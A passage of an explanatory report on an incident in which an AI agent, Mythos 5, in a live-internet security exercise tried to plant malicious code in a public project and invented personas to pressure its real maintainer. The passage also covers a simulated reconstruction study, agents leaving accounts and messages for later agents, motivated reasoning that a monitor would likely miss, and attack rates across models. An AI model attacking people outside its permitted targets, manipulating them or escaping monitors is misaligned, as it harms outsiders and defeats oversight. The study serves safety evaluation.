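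In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting the code. A person spotted the code and rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm, but its security staff didn't notice unusual traffic until three days after the actions began. They then stopped the runs within an hour.

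AISI names several causes. The task was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it seem impossible without going beyond the permitted targets. The agents also had no instruction to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need one. But some agents broke the limits even in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The live internet also made the runs harder to interpret. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these, so the 122 runs were not independent. Some later failures might not have happened without the earlier ones. In a simulation, a reset would have removed the messages.

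### Reconstructing the attack in simulation

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the attack in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* to study it without endangering anyone else. When a long task fills the space a model has for text, the software replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary of the original run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then restarted the task from there, with a language model writing the outside world's replies and using facts from the original record where it could.

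The researchers varied the information in the summary by first replacing misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved, and then adding up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the agent was on the live internet, and that the attack would affect real people. For each model, they ran 25 simulations in each of nine settings, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225. They counted a run as a continued attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

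Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section saying that the maintainer was real and outside the exercise, and that the model must not attack. The model still continued in 3 of 25 runs (95 per cent confidence interval about 3 to 31 per cent). However, the summary contradicted itself because it still listed the next steps of the attack. In practice, such a ban would also usually come from the developer or the user.

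The researchers also stopped at the same points and asked the model about the situation. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Like a consistency check, this compares the model's answer with its action. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked, though its reasoning more often mentioned that the situation might be a safety test. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear contradiction remained in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

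When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for calling him simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 per cent, it cited the date, 2026, the same mistake that CyberScoop reports from Anthropic's incident. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found, in any model, were reasons for calling the maintainer simulated.

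Mythos 5 also called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. A language model reviewed the 25 runs and found that new information pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and towards a link in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish its task. They suspect training rewarded this habit but had too little information about the training to check. The habit also makes a model's actions harder to judge. Anthropic found that one of its automatic monitors would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions seem harmless.

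### How often other models attacked

The reconstruction covers only one incident. To see whether the behaviour was more common, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool replies were fabricated |
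|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | under 10% |

For Mythos 5 and Opus 5, the last column comes from 100 separate runs. Fabricated replies are ones somebody invented instead of running the tool. Models also considered a less suspicious possibility, that the exercise contained a simulated copy of a website. Most models raised it in more than half of their runs, but all except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the websites were real than that they were simulated.

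These rates could be too high or too low. They may be too high if a model attacked because it had concluded that nobody real was involved. This is a particular concern for GPT-6 Astra, which correctly believed that its tools were simulated. It still went beyond the targets in its instructions, but its 32 per cent rate may not predict what it would do to real people.

The rates may be too low if a model recognised a test of its behaviour and held back. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2 per cent of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the run as one 45 per cent of the time. Newer Anthropic models mentioned the possibility much more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models are safer or only better at recognising tests.

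GPT-5.5's result of zero attacks is also limited evidence that it wouldn't attack a real website. When it stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account, rather than the harm it might do. The auditor had invented those obstacles, and a real website might not have them. Opus 4.8 reached the text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, so it might have attacked more often in longer tests.

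Anthropic had a similar problem when it simulated its own Mythos 5 incident with newer models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because the environment was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in a simulation. A model that attacks whenever it decides that its surroundings are simulated will sometimes be wrong. Mythos 5 said that a real person was part of a simulation, and OpenAI reports that its models reason about being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic from real use.

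### What a reconstruction can establish

Reconstructing a failure in simulation can show whether it was a fluke. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications, so its original decision to continue can't have depended on an unlucky choice of words. Because the attack also happened outside the simulation, it is hard to dismiss the simulated attacks as products of the simulator.

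A simulation can also test explanations by changing one thing at a time, which nobody can do with the original incident. The clarifications did not stop Mythos 5, which is evidence against the explanation that it simply lacked information about the maintainer. An explicit ban reduced continued attacks from 25 runs in 25 to 3. This suggests that the lack of a ban mattered in the original incident, but also that AISI could not have relied on a ban alone.

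The reconstruction provides less evidence about how such attacks begin. The summary described an attack already under way, so the experiment measured whether a model would continue it. The other models were given a plan that Mythos 5 had made, and some that continued it might never have thought of it themselves. A reconstruction also cannot establish what Mythos 5 had recognised about its situation during the original run. The main evidence for that is its written reasoning, which may not show what determined its actions.

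Researchers also can't use a reconstructed failure to measure how far the simulator exaggerates or understates the danger, since they chose the incident because it had gone wrong. The 60 per cent from the 100 exercises can't be compared directly with the 9 runs in 43 on the live internet, because the tasks and the definition of a failure were different. It would be fairer to run AISI's original exercise in simulation from the beginning and count the same unsanctioned actions. If Mythos 5 took them in far more or far fewer than 21 per cent of the simulated runs, the simulator would probably be distorting its behaviour. The messages agents left for one another would complicate even this comparison.
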